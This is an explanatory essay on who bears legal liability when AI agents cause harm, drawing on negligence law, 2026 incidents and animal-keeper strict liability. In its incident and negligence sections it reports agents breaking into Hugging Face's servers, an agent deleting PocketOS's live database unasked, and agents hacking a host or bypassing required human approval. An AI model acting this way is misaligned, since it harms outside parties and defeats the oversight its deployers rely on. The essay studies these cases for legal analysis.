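# Legal responsibility for AI agents that their deployers cannot control

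## Who controls an AI agent, and why responsibility is hard to assign

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Most businesses that use agents license them from the company that trained the underlying model or from a firm that built a product around it. These businesses cannot retrain the agent or predict everything it will do. If it harms an outsider, a court has to decide whether the loss falls on the business that used the agent, the company that made it, or the victim.

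AI has no legal personality in English law, as the law firm Mills & Reeve noted in *FutureProof* (2026), so an agent cannot own money or be sued. The same is true in American law. Unless a person or company is liable for the harm an agent causes, nobody is. The fullest attempt to work out who is liable in England and Wales is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published it on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The taskforce concluded that existing English law can largely cope without a special regime for AI, as SCL reported in *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). That view does not bind any court, and judges have decided few cases so far. It also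 leaves open which of the existing rules fits an agent best.

In a hypothetical case, a small travel company with $200,000 in assets licenses an AI agent and tells it to fix a booking error. The agent enters a supplier's computer system and deletes records without being asked to, and the supplier loses $1,000,000. No contract between the travel company and the supplier covers such a loss.

### The parties and what each of them controls

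The case has four parties. The developer is the company that trained the model and decides how it behaves. The deployer is the business or person that uses the agent for its own purposes but did not design it, here the travel company. The user is whoever types the instruction, here an employee. Someone who runs a personal agent at home is both deployer and user. The supplier is the outside victim, who chose neither the agent nor the company that used it.

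Real supply chains are longer. The law firm Burges Salmon sets out the list the taskforce worked from: data providers, developers of the basic model, developers of applications built on it, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. Another firm, A&O Shearman, notes that the taskforce counted this complexity as a practical source of uncertainty. A victim who knows only that records are missing may need to find out how several companies' products worked together before deciding whom to sue.

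A deployer controls a good deal. It chooses the agent's task, its tools, and the systems and accounts it may reach. It can require an employee to approve certain actions, watch the agent at work, and switch it off. Controls of this kind are central to the Singapore government's guidance for businesses, which its Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the guidance is voluntary and covers both firms that build their own agents and firms that use other companies' agents, and all of them remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The guidance also advises firms to tie agents to a human user or department that authorises their actions, and to settle with model developers who is responsible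 for what, according to the law firm CMS in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*.

The travel company could have limited its agent to the company's own booking records, or required an employee to confirm every deletion. But an agent that stops for approval at each step saves little labour. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), an analysis of American liability law, Gabison and Xian point out that human oversight is expensive. They add that it is impractical to anticipate every situation when describing a task, so written instructions cannot cover everything.

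The deployer does not control how a model is trained or the tendencies that result, such as how far the model will go when something blocks its task. The developer, or the firm that sells the finished product, also controls updates, so a deployer that tested an agent in March may be running a different model in April. The taskforce thought that software updates could support a duty of care on the application developer, which A&O Shearman lists among the findings that may surprise readers.

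Knowledge is divided in the same way. Gabison and Xian point out that users may struggle to spot a defect in an agent and, if they do spot it, may be unable to change how the agent works. Developers cannot anticipate every way customers will use a model. The travel company knew which supplier it dealt with and what a booking record was worth, while the developer knew, or could have found out, how often its model took drastic steps that nobody had requested.

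### Three meanings of "cannot control"

People who say that a deployer cannot control its agent may mean that the deployer cannot foresee what the agent will do. Gabison and Xian note that an agent's behaviour can change when a user rewords a request without altering its meaning. Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026) recounts how MyCity, New York City's chatbot for people starting businesses, told employers that they could take a cut of workers' tips, though nobody at City Hall had written that answer. For lawyers, whether a deployer could foresee that kind of act matters more than whether it could foresee the particular act. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the taskforce thought a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

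A deployer may also be unable to steer the agent while it runs. The agent may act faster than a person can read, or spread its work too widely for anyone to follow, so the deployer may learn of harm too late for an off switch to be of much use. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center described to Farrar an agent that divides one task among thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

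Deployers also cannot change the model's design. A travel company might know that agents sometimes delete things they should not, and might watch its own agent closely, but still be unable to make the model less likely to do so. It can restrict the agent or stop using it, but only the developer can retrain the model. This inability separates deployers from developers more sharply than the inability to foresee an agent's actions or stop them in time, which developers may share.

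### Two incidents of 2026

OpenAI was in that position in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its own models' hacking ability, with no customer involved, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that it had deliberately reduced the models' usual refusals for the test. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, according to the company's fuller account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents looking for answers to the test began targeting Hugging Face's systems on 10 July. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, and used four accounts on four other services.

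Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. When it published the disclosure, it did not know whose agents had gained access, and it had no defendant to name until OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that the agents were its own. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff had made the connection the next day.

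OpenAI wrote that no human had directed the agents' dangerous actions, but judging by its own account, its surprise seems partly avoidable. In late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, neither of which should have been possible, and the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realize this was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. After the breach OpenAI took steps that no customer of an AI company could take. It locked away the model, increased alignment training, which aims to make models act as their makers intend, and put more computing power into monitoring.

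Farrar presents the breach as one version of a future in which regulators struggle to hold anyone accountable for an agent. It fits only partly, because one company had trained the models, set the test and run the agents. The remedy remains unsettled. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw "no malicious intent", The Record reported. He asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power instead of suing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July, Constantin reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026).

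On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". According to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026), the group relies on California's unfair competition law, claims that the incident diverted its own work and resources, and wants a court order restraining OpenAI's conduct. California already bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. OpenAI calls the suit without merit, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

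The deletion of PocketOS's database three months earlier was a smaller incident with a more complicated set of parties. PocketOS, which sells reservation software to car-rental firms, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from a different company, Anthropic. It kept its data with a cloud provider, Railway. The AI Incident Database dates the event to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had been doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a problem with a credential and, without being asked, deleted the live database and its attached backups in nine seconds.

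PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, its customers, mostly small rental firms, had no bookings for people who came to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records and emails. Railway had recovered the database by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

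Crane blamed two suppliers, Cursor and Railway. The agent broke both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules against taking destructive steps unasked. Crane wrote that Railway let a single request destroy live data without confirmation and gave every access key sweeping powers without warning customers. Railway disputed part of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that narrower keys existed and that PocketOS's key had the widest access available, though he conceded that Railway's set-up process had not made the choice obvious. He also agreed that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Crane put off discussing Anthropic's share of responsibility, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Anthropic or Cursor.

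Each of the four companies had some control over what happened, but none had full control. PocketOS held the key but, according to Crane, did not know what it gave access to. Anthropic could change the model's tendencies but not where PocketOS kept its keys. The rental firms had no control. Their position was most like that of the supplier in the travel case, except that they were PocketOS's paying customers and could rely on their contracts with it.

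### The legal ideas

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can claim compensation. Unlike contract law, tort law imposes duties on people whether or not they have agreed to them, so it matters to people who have no contract with each other. The supplier in the travel case has no promise to enforce, so it must show that someone committed a tort against it, or is legally responsible for one, and that the tort caused its loss.

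Most tort claims depend on fault. A defendant is at fault if it intended harm or, far more often, was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. A company that took reasonable care owes nothing under this rule, however large the loss. Reasonable care can include care over other people's work. Gabison and Xian note that American law recognises negligence in choosing an agent and in supervising one. The supplier would therefore ask what checks the travel company made before licensing the agent, and why the agent could get into somebody else's system.

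Strict liability is liability without proof that the defendant was careless. The claimant must still show that a strict liability rule covers the case and that the animal, product or activity caused the harm. Liability for defective products is the usual modern example, although Gabison and Xian observe that American courts judging a product's design sometimes ask whether a better design was available, which is close to asking whether the defendant was careless.

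Vicarious liability holds one person responsible for another's tort because of the relationship between them. An employer is liable for an employee's careless driving on a delivery round even if the employer chose, trained and supervised the driver with all due care. The doctrine is hard to apply to AI agents because they have no legal personality, and so cannot commit a tort for which someone else could be liable.

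Tort law has two aims that bear on all of these rules, compensation and deterrence, and they diverge in the travel case. Compensation means restoring the victim, as far as money can, to the position it would have been in without the harm. Unless the travel company has insurance, a judgment against it alone yields at most $200,000 and leaves the supplier at least $800,000 short. Deterrence means that the prospect of paying leads people to prevent harm. It works only on someone who has money to lose and some means of prevention. Tyler Whitmer, who founded the group suing OpenAI, told Lotz that he wanted a court order to "incentivize" the industry to change how it develops models. A judgment against the travel company would do that only indirectly.

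Legal economists often recommend placing liability on whoever can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. Gabison and Xian report that many scholars use this reasoning to support strict liability for AI providers, since users may be unable to alter the agent. But the PocketOS deletion suggests that the developer is not always the one who can take the cheapest precaution. Within days, Railway changed its system so that every deletion waits 48 hours and a customer can undo it, which required no retraining of any model.

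## Negligence and the harms it leaves uncompensated

Railway introduced its 48-hour delay only after PocketOS lost its data. In a negligence claim, a court would ask whether a reasonable company in Railway's position would have introduced it earlier. To recover anything in England and Wales or in the United States, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, that the defendant breached the duty by taking less than reasonable care, that the breach caused the loss, and that the law allows recovery for that kind of loss.

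For a victim without a contract, negligence is usually the main claim available. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took this view in its legal statement and saw no conceptual reason why negligence could not apply to AI. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, reports the views of a working group that considered agents in particular. The group had more than 20 members from Singapore's legal community, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and most of them thought contract and negligence could deal with many cases, perhaps with some adaptation. Solicitors Journal observed that no decided case appears to be directly on point.

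### The claim against the deployer

The travel company would struggle to deny that it owed the supplier a duty of care, because it did business with the supplier and used an agent that could reach the supplier's system. Whittaker reports that the taskforce thought a careless user of AI would probably be liable for foreseeable harm. The harder argument would be over breach, which depends on what a reasonable travel company would have done to prevent the deletion.

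American courts often answer that question with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). A defendant who skips a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

English judges rarely write this out, but they weigh much the same things. A precaution that would remove only part of the risk should be weighed against that part.

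Suppose the travel company's agent can use every account that an employee can use, and that this creates a 0.5% chance each year that the agent will destroy $1,000,000 worth of a supplier's records. The expected loss is 0.005 × $1,000,000, or $5,000 a year. Limiting the agent to the company's own booking records would cost $1,500 a year in staff time and cut the chance to 0.1%. This would reduce the expected loss by $4,000 a year, which is more than the limit costs, so a company that does not limit the agent's access is careless.

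The company could also pay someone $30,000 a year to approve every action. Reasonable care does not require this, because only $1,000 of expected loss remains, and even a perfect check would cost thirty times what it saved.

These figures are invented, and a real court would struggle to find better ones because a deployer seldom knows how often its agent does something drastic. Courts therefore look at what careful businesses do. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thought that judges assessing professionals who use AI would probably consider industry guidance, expert evidence and how the professional chose and tested the model. It also thought that a professional who failed to investigate an untested provider, or to oversee an AI system's output, would probably be negligent.

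The Singapore group was less sure how much oversight to expect. It discussed a hypothetical in which Alice tells a personal assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class when registration opens at midnight. Her details are in an online document whose host has taken its service down for maintenance. The agent hacks into the host's servers, causing more disruption and exposing other customers' documents. The group suggested judging Alice by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do, and doubted that such a user should have to watch a general-purpose agent constantly. For businesses, it discussed matching oversight to risk and reserving human approval for more significant decisions.

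A careless deployer is liable only for loss that its carelessness caused, and courts usually test this by asking whether the loss would have happened without the breach. Alice had told her agent to ask before any high-impact action. In its written reasoning, the agent counted the hack as high-impact but went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up. A better-worded instruction would probably not have stopped it, so bad wording would probably not have caused the loss. Some technical limits might also fail to stop an agent. One member of the group described an agent that needed a manager's approval to put new code into use, could not reach him, and found a way around the requirement.

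A model's written reasoning is also weak evidence of why it acted. IMDA warns that such explanations may not accurately show every step behind a decision. The travel company's best-documented explanation of the deletion could therefore be wrong.

### The claim against the developer

The developer has no dealings with the supplier, so a duty of care is harder to establish. According to Whittaker, the taskforce thought that the developer of a narrowly targeted application was likely to be liable, but that the developer of a general-purpose model was mostly unlikely to be liable for uses that nobody could foresee or that others had not tested enough.

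That distinction helps the developer less in the travel case than it might seem to, because fixing a booking error is an ordinary use of an agent and the surprising part was how the agent did it. The case fits better under the taskforce's general view of autonomous acts, which depends on whether acts of that kind were foreseeable. The taskforce added that much would depend on the system's capabilities and limits, its autonomy, and how closely someone supervised it or should have done so, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

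In Singapore, a claimant must also show proximity, meaning a sufficiently close and direct relationship with the defendant. The working group worried that if the company that built Alice's agent owed a duty to everyone the agent might reach, it would owe a duty to the whole world. The group's possible answer was that such companies intend their products to be used at scale and routinely fix security flaws after release, though a court would still have to limit the duty.

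If there is a duty, the supplier must show what the developer should have done differently. The group's list for a model developer included:

- training the model to follow users' instructions;
- building safeguards against illegal or harmful acts;
- telling other companies about remaining weaknesses, such as how reliably the model asks for human confirmation.

Members disagreed about how far these responsibilities go. Some would limit developers to general risks, while others thought that they should do more.

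Proving any of this would be expensive. The supplier might need the developer's test results and details of its training data, which the developer may resist handing over because they are proprietary. Some members of the Singapore group thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to pinpoint what went wrong. Others replied that courts have long dealt with technical evidence and could adapt.

The taskforce was more optimistic. According to A&O Shearman, it identified several ways to fill gaps in the evidence. A court can draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep records, and experts can run simulations with different safeguards. English courts have also relaxed the usual test of causation. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers who had breathed asbestos dust at several jobs could not show which employer's dust had made them ill. The House of Lords let them recover damages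 because each careless employer had materially increased the risk. But courts have not applied that rule outside personal injury, so it would be little help to a supplier that has lost data.

### When everyone took reasonable care

Suppose that 10,000 businesses like the travel company have limited their agents' permissions, and that each still has a 0.1% chance a year of destroying $1 million worth of someone's records. The developer can expect ten such incidents a year, costing outsiders $10 million. Extra training that costs $4 million a year and halves the number of incidents would prevent $5 million in losses, so a reasonable developer would pay for it. Halving the number again might cost $20 million and prevent only $2.5 million in losses. A developer that declines to spend the $20 million has still taken reasonable care.

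Five suppliers a year then lose $1,000,000 each. Because the developer and the businesses that used the agents were all careful, none of the five can recover anything in negligence, even from a developer that could easily afford to pay.

The law has long accepted such results. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit out of a ground injured a woman standing in the road. Players had hit balls that far only about six times in thirty years. The House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent, because the risk was so small that a reasonable person could disregard it, and she recovered nothing. But a cricket club rarely injures passers-by, while a developer with thousands of customers can predict roughly how many strangers its agents will harm each year, though not which ones.

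A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce accepted that, without negligence or deliberate fault, those who develop, deploy or operate AI will generally not be liable to people with whom they have no contract. SCL notes a limited exception for defective products. The taskforce also acknowledged that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable as systems become more autonomous, unless they develop the existing law.

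The Singapore group concluded that the hack could have happened even if everyone involved with Alice's agent took reasonable care. It did not decide who should bear the loss, but suggested looking at what each company had disclosed, how the benefits of the agent were shared, whether relying on the agent was reasonable, and what insurance existed.

### Foreseeability

Foreseeability can matter at three points in a negligence claim. At the duty stage, a judge may ask whether someone in the defendant's position could have foreseen harm to people like the claimant. In some American states, a judge who answers no can end the case before a jury hears it. At the breach stage, foreseeability affects the P in Hand's formula, since nobody has to guard against a danger that no reasonable person would think of. At the last stage, which American lawyers call proximate cause and English lawyers call remoteness,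 the court asks whether the defendant should have foreseen that type of harm.

The exact way the harm came about usually does not have to be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole in Edinburgh unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy took one of the lamps, which fell into the manhole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, so the boy won. The Singapore group applied the same reasoning to a company whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it should have foreseen that a trading agent could lose people money.

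Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. The supplier's harm was easy to foresee if described as "loss of business records", but much harder if described as "a break-in at another company by software sent to correct a booking". The Singapore group found it arguable that hacking was an abnormal escalation for a personal assistant. Its paper appeared in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach became public, and a defendant would find that argument harder to make now.

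Some members went further and argued that, since everyone knows agents do unexpected things, anyone who builds or uses one should be treated as having foreseen such behavior. The group doubted that this would establish foreseeability without a defined type of harm. Even if it did, the claimant would still have to prove that the defendant was careless.

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) proposes a change for American states where judges examine the particular facts closely before recognising a duty of care. He wants those judges to use broad categories that favour claimants, treating it as foreseeable that an autonomous agent might injure someone through misalignment (pursuing aims its makers did not intend), malfunction or misuse. Juries and judges would still examine the facts closely when deciding breach and proximate cause, which he hopes will prevent unlimited liability.

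He justifies this by arguing that developers chose to make agents hard to predict. They often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of making systems understandable, and they give up direct control so that agents can work alone. In his view, it would be unfair to let developers rely on unpredictability they created.

That argument is more convincing about autonomy than about opacity. A developer can decide whether an agent may act without approval, and members of the Singapore group also regarded autonomy as a design choice. It is less clear that any developer could build an equally capable model whose workings people understand. Deployers also make choices about autonomy, as the travel company did when it let its agent work unsupervised. Abungu, however, is concerned with claims against developers, and he limits his proposal to personal injury, so it would not help the supplier.

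In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) sees less need for change. He criticises scholars who assume that AI's unpredictability makes existing law inadequate, and argues that AI mostly resembles traditional products. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical negligence, for example, where nobody can be sure how a patient would have responded to different treatment. He would make targeted adjustments for very complex systems and for those that mostly benefit people other than the developer or deployer.

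Abungu and Herbosch agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Abungu reports that Herbosch would also allow liability where a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm, even if not the details. They differ over whether courts will reach that result without changing how they decide duty. Abungu cites other scholars who warn that judges could disagree about whether the same accident was foreseeable, which is a good reason to want a clearer rule.

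### Losses that are only financial

Another problem is that nobody was hurt and the supplier may have lost only money. Negligence law protects people's bodies and property much more readily than their finances. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the electricity cable to a factory. The English Court of Appeal awarded damages for the metal spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not for the profit the factory would have made on other metal while the power was off.

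Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* explains that under English law, negligence claims for purely financial harm generally require a "special relationship" in which the defendant voluntarily took responsibility towards the claimant. An accountant who knows that an investor will rely on a report may have such a relationship with the investor. The travel company bought services from the supplier but never undertook to look after the supplier's records, and the developer had probably never heard of the supplier.

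American courts also restrict these claims, though the rules vary by state. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost when a huge gas leak drove residents away, because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage.

One reason for the restriction is that financial losses can spread without any obvious end. Deleted bookings harm the supplier, then hotels, then the hotels' own suppliers. The supplier would try to avoid the restriction by arguing that deleting its records damaged its property. That argument may not succeed, because American courts have disagreed, mainly in insurance disputes, about whether lost data counts as physical damage.

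In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for governing general-purpose models, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that risky activities bring to others. To address the harms it leaves uncompensated, he wants courts to extend developers' duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

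If a person in the travel case had deliberately broken into the supplier's system and deleted its records, they would have committed a serious wrong and could not avoid liability because the supplier had lost only money. When an agent does the same thing, there may be no person who intended it, so the supplier has to rely on negligence, where the restriction on financial losses applies. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, the developer would owe the supplier a duty even though the loss was purely financial. The concern about losses spreading would be weaker for the supplier's claim, since the agent entered the supplier's own system, than for claims by the hotels further along the chain.

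Ramakrishnan also proposes a negligence rule modeled on the malfunction doctrine in American product liability law. That doctrine lets a claimant rely on the way a product failed instead of identifying the exact defect. Under his rule, if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

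Courts have long made similar inferences in simpler cases. When a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by in *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), the court held that the accident itself was evidence of negligence, because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses when people take care. It is harder to say whether agents usually stay out of other companies' systems when developers take care. If some break-ins happen however careful the developer is, as the Singapore group feared, a break-in is weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel.

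The rule would still help the supplier a great deal, because the supplier could reach a jury without first finding the mistake in the developer's files. But the developer could show how it had trained and tested the model, and a jury that believed the developer had taken reasonable care should find in its favour. The five suppliers' losses would therefore remain uncompensated if juries judged accurately, although a developer might settle some of the claims to avoid a trial. Ramakrishnan himself thinks tort law is not enough, partly because the threat of liability may discourage developers from investigating risks.

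### "The AI did it"

Defendants have already tried to blame an AI system itself. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a passenger booking flights after his grandmother's death asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. When he sought the money, the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal in British Columbia took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

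The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but English law would probably lead to a similar result. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce concluded that businesses cannot avoid responsibility simply because a chatbot produced the false information. A&O Shearman adds that a court would probably treat a chatbot's statement as the company's own if the company presented the chatbot as speaking with its authority. Moffatt still had two advantages over the supplier. The airline owed him a duty of care as a customer, even though he had lost only money, and the tribunal found that the airline had been careless.

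California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm, so it covers both the travel company and the developer.

AB 316 removes one excuse but leaves defendants' other defences in place. They can still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly or wholly at fault. The travel company could say that it had limited the agent's permissions and that the developer was to blame. The developer could say that it had trained and tested the model properly, or that nobody could have foreseen this type of harm. The statute does not make anyone liable without fault, so the supplier's negligence claim would fail in California too if a court accepted that both defendants had taken reasonable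 care.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, took a similar position on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He objected to companies describing agents as if they were people to avoid responsibility for results the companies had caused. He also thought existing law should be tried before Congress passes anything new. Within days, reports confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI safety, over incidents in which agents had operated outside their test environments.

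Ferguson's comparison works best when an agent does what someone told it to. The travel company's employee asked for a corrected booking and never mentioned deleting anything, so a court would still have to decide whether the company had been careless. The FTC's powers would not get the supplier its money, because private businesses cannot sue under the FTC Act. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly suited to agents. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to have accessed a computer intentionally, and nobody at the travel company intended to enter the supplier's system.

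## Strict liability of animal keepers applied to AI agents

The five suppliers who recover nothing in negligence need a rule that holds the defendant liable however careful it was. The common law has long had such a rule for animals. Like an AI agent, an animal acts on its own, cannot own money or be sued, and has a keeper who cannot predict everything it will do. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes strict liability for owned animals as one way modern law traces harm done by a thing back to a person. The victim does not have to show that the animal committed a tort, so an AI agent's lack of legal personality would not be the obstacle it is in vicarious liability.

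In England, strict liability claims over animals succeed more often than negligence claims, according to *Liability for animals* (Mulheron, 2016). Negligence claims usually fail, often because the animal had never shown the harmful behaviour before and a reasonable keeper would have done nothing differently.

### The common-law rule

In *May v Burdett* (1846), a monkey bit a woman. Its keeper knew that it habitually bit people, but he argued that the claim had to fail for lack of an allegation that he had secured it carelessly. The court disagreed because it considered the wrong to be keeping the monkey once he knew that it bit people.

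For some kinds of animal, judges stopped requiring proof that the keeper knew the animal was dangerous. *Filburn v People's Palace* (1890) made the exhibitors of an elephant liable to a man it had attacked, because elephants as a kind were dangerous and anyone who kept one did so at their own risk. The common law thus divided animals into wild and domestic kinds. Mulheron lists elephants, bears, lions and monkeys as wild, and dogs, cats, horses and cattle as domestic. Courts presumed that the keeper of a wild animal knew it was dangerous, and did not let the keeper prove otherwise. The victim of a domestic animal had to prove scienter, meaning that the keeper knew of that particular animal's tendency to do that kind of harm.

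Strict liability depended more on the kind of animal than on the individual animal. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a barking dog frightened a trained circus elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured the woman inside. The judge accepted that this elephant might be no more dangerous than a cow, but still held the circus strictly liable. In *McQuaker v Goddard* (1940), a camel crushed a man's hand at a zoo. The zoo's experts testified that camels everywhere live under human control and carry people and goods. The court classed the camel as domestic, and the man lost because the zoo did not know that this particular camel had ever bitten anyone.

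Under the rule for domestic animals, an owner who has seen a dog lunge at visitors already knows enough to be liable if it later bites someone. The rule's common name, the "one bite" rule, is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests that the first bite is free. The owner's knowledge had to be actual, but Mulheron notes that it could come from hearsay or from an employee in charge of the animal. In one case, a nine-year-old girl's knowledge was enough to make her father liable.

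A separate rule, known as cattle trespass, covered straying livestock. If cattle or sheep wandered onto a neighbour's land and ate the crops, their owner was liable for the damage without proof of fault or knowledge.

### The modern rules

American courts still apply the common law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises it in Restatements, which often persuade courts but do not bind them. Under section 22 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm*, the owner or possessor of a wild animal is strictly liable for physical harm it causes. A wild animal is one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. Under section 23, the owner or possessor of any other animal is strictly liable only if the animal has a dangerous tendency that is abnormal for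 its category, the owner or possessor knows or has reason to know of the tendency, and the harm results from it.

Many states have stricter rules for dogs. California's statute makes an owner liable for a bite even if the dog had never been vicious before.

In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* replaced the common-law rules. Section 2(1) makes any keeper of an animal of a dangerous species liable for any damage it causes. Under section 6(2), a species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its fully grown animals are normally likely either to cause severe damage unless restrained or to cause severe damage if they cause any. Liability does not depend on the keeper's knowledge or on the animal escaping. A textbook chapter from Oxford University Press explains that a keeper would be liable if an elephant merely stumbled and caused damage.

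Section 2(2) covers every other species. The keeper is liable if the victim proves all of the following:

- (a) the damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal caused it;
- (b) this likelihood came from characteristics that are not normal in the species, or that are normal only at particular times or in particular circumstances;
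- (c) the keeper knew of those characteristics, or an employee in charge of the animal did.

Mulheron reports that the courts read "likely" in condition (a) as "reasonably to be expected", which can include events of fairly low probability but not mere possibilities. In *Whippey v Jones* (2009), a Great Dane bounded up to a runner, who fell down a riverbank and broke his ankle. The dog had never done more than bark at people from a distance, so the injury was not reasonably to be expected.

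Section 5 removes liability if the damage was wholly the victim's fault or the victim voluntarily accepted the risk, and often if the victim was trespassing where the animal was kept. Section 10 lets a court reduce the damages of a victim who was partly to blame.

Under section 6(3), anyone who owns an animal or has it in their possession is its keeper. If both ownership and possession end, the last keeper remains responsible until somebody else becomes the keeper, so nobody can avoid liability by turning a dangerous dog loose. A person who takes in an animal only to stop it causing damage, or to return it to its owner, does not become its keeper.

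Judges have criticised the drafting of section 2(2) ever since. One called it "grotesque", and a judge who dismissed a fallen rider's claim in 2025 remarked on fifty years of criticism, as Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 256* (2025) reports. Anyone who proposes the Act as a model for AI would be wise to keep its structure but write clearer wording.

### *Mirvahedy v Henley*

The leading case on the Act, the House of Lords' *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), shows how broadly it can apply. One night in August 1996, Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home in Devon when a horse ran across a dual carriageway and crashed into his car, seriously injuring him. The horse belonged to Andrew and Susan Henley, who kept it in a field with two others. According to the judgment, something unknown had badly frightened all three horses. They pushed over an electric wire fence and a wooden one, then fled for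 more than a mile to the main road.

Mirvahedy first claimed in negligence, arguing that the Henleys had not fenced the field properly. The trial judge rejected that claim, and Mirvahedy did not appeal. The judge also rejected his claim under section 2(2), but the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling, and the Henleys appealed to the House of Lords, then the highest court.

Only condition (b) was in dispute. Horses do not normally bolt through fences, but any horse may do so if frightened enough. The question was whether the Act covers an ordinary horse that behaves as horses do in an emergency, and earlier judges had disagreed about this. According to the National Archives' *Bodey v Hall*, the wider reading took its name from *Cummings v Granger* (1977), a case about a guard dog, and the narrower one from *Breedon v Lampard* (1985).

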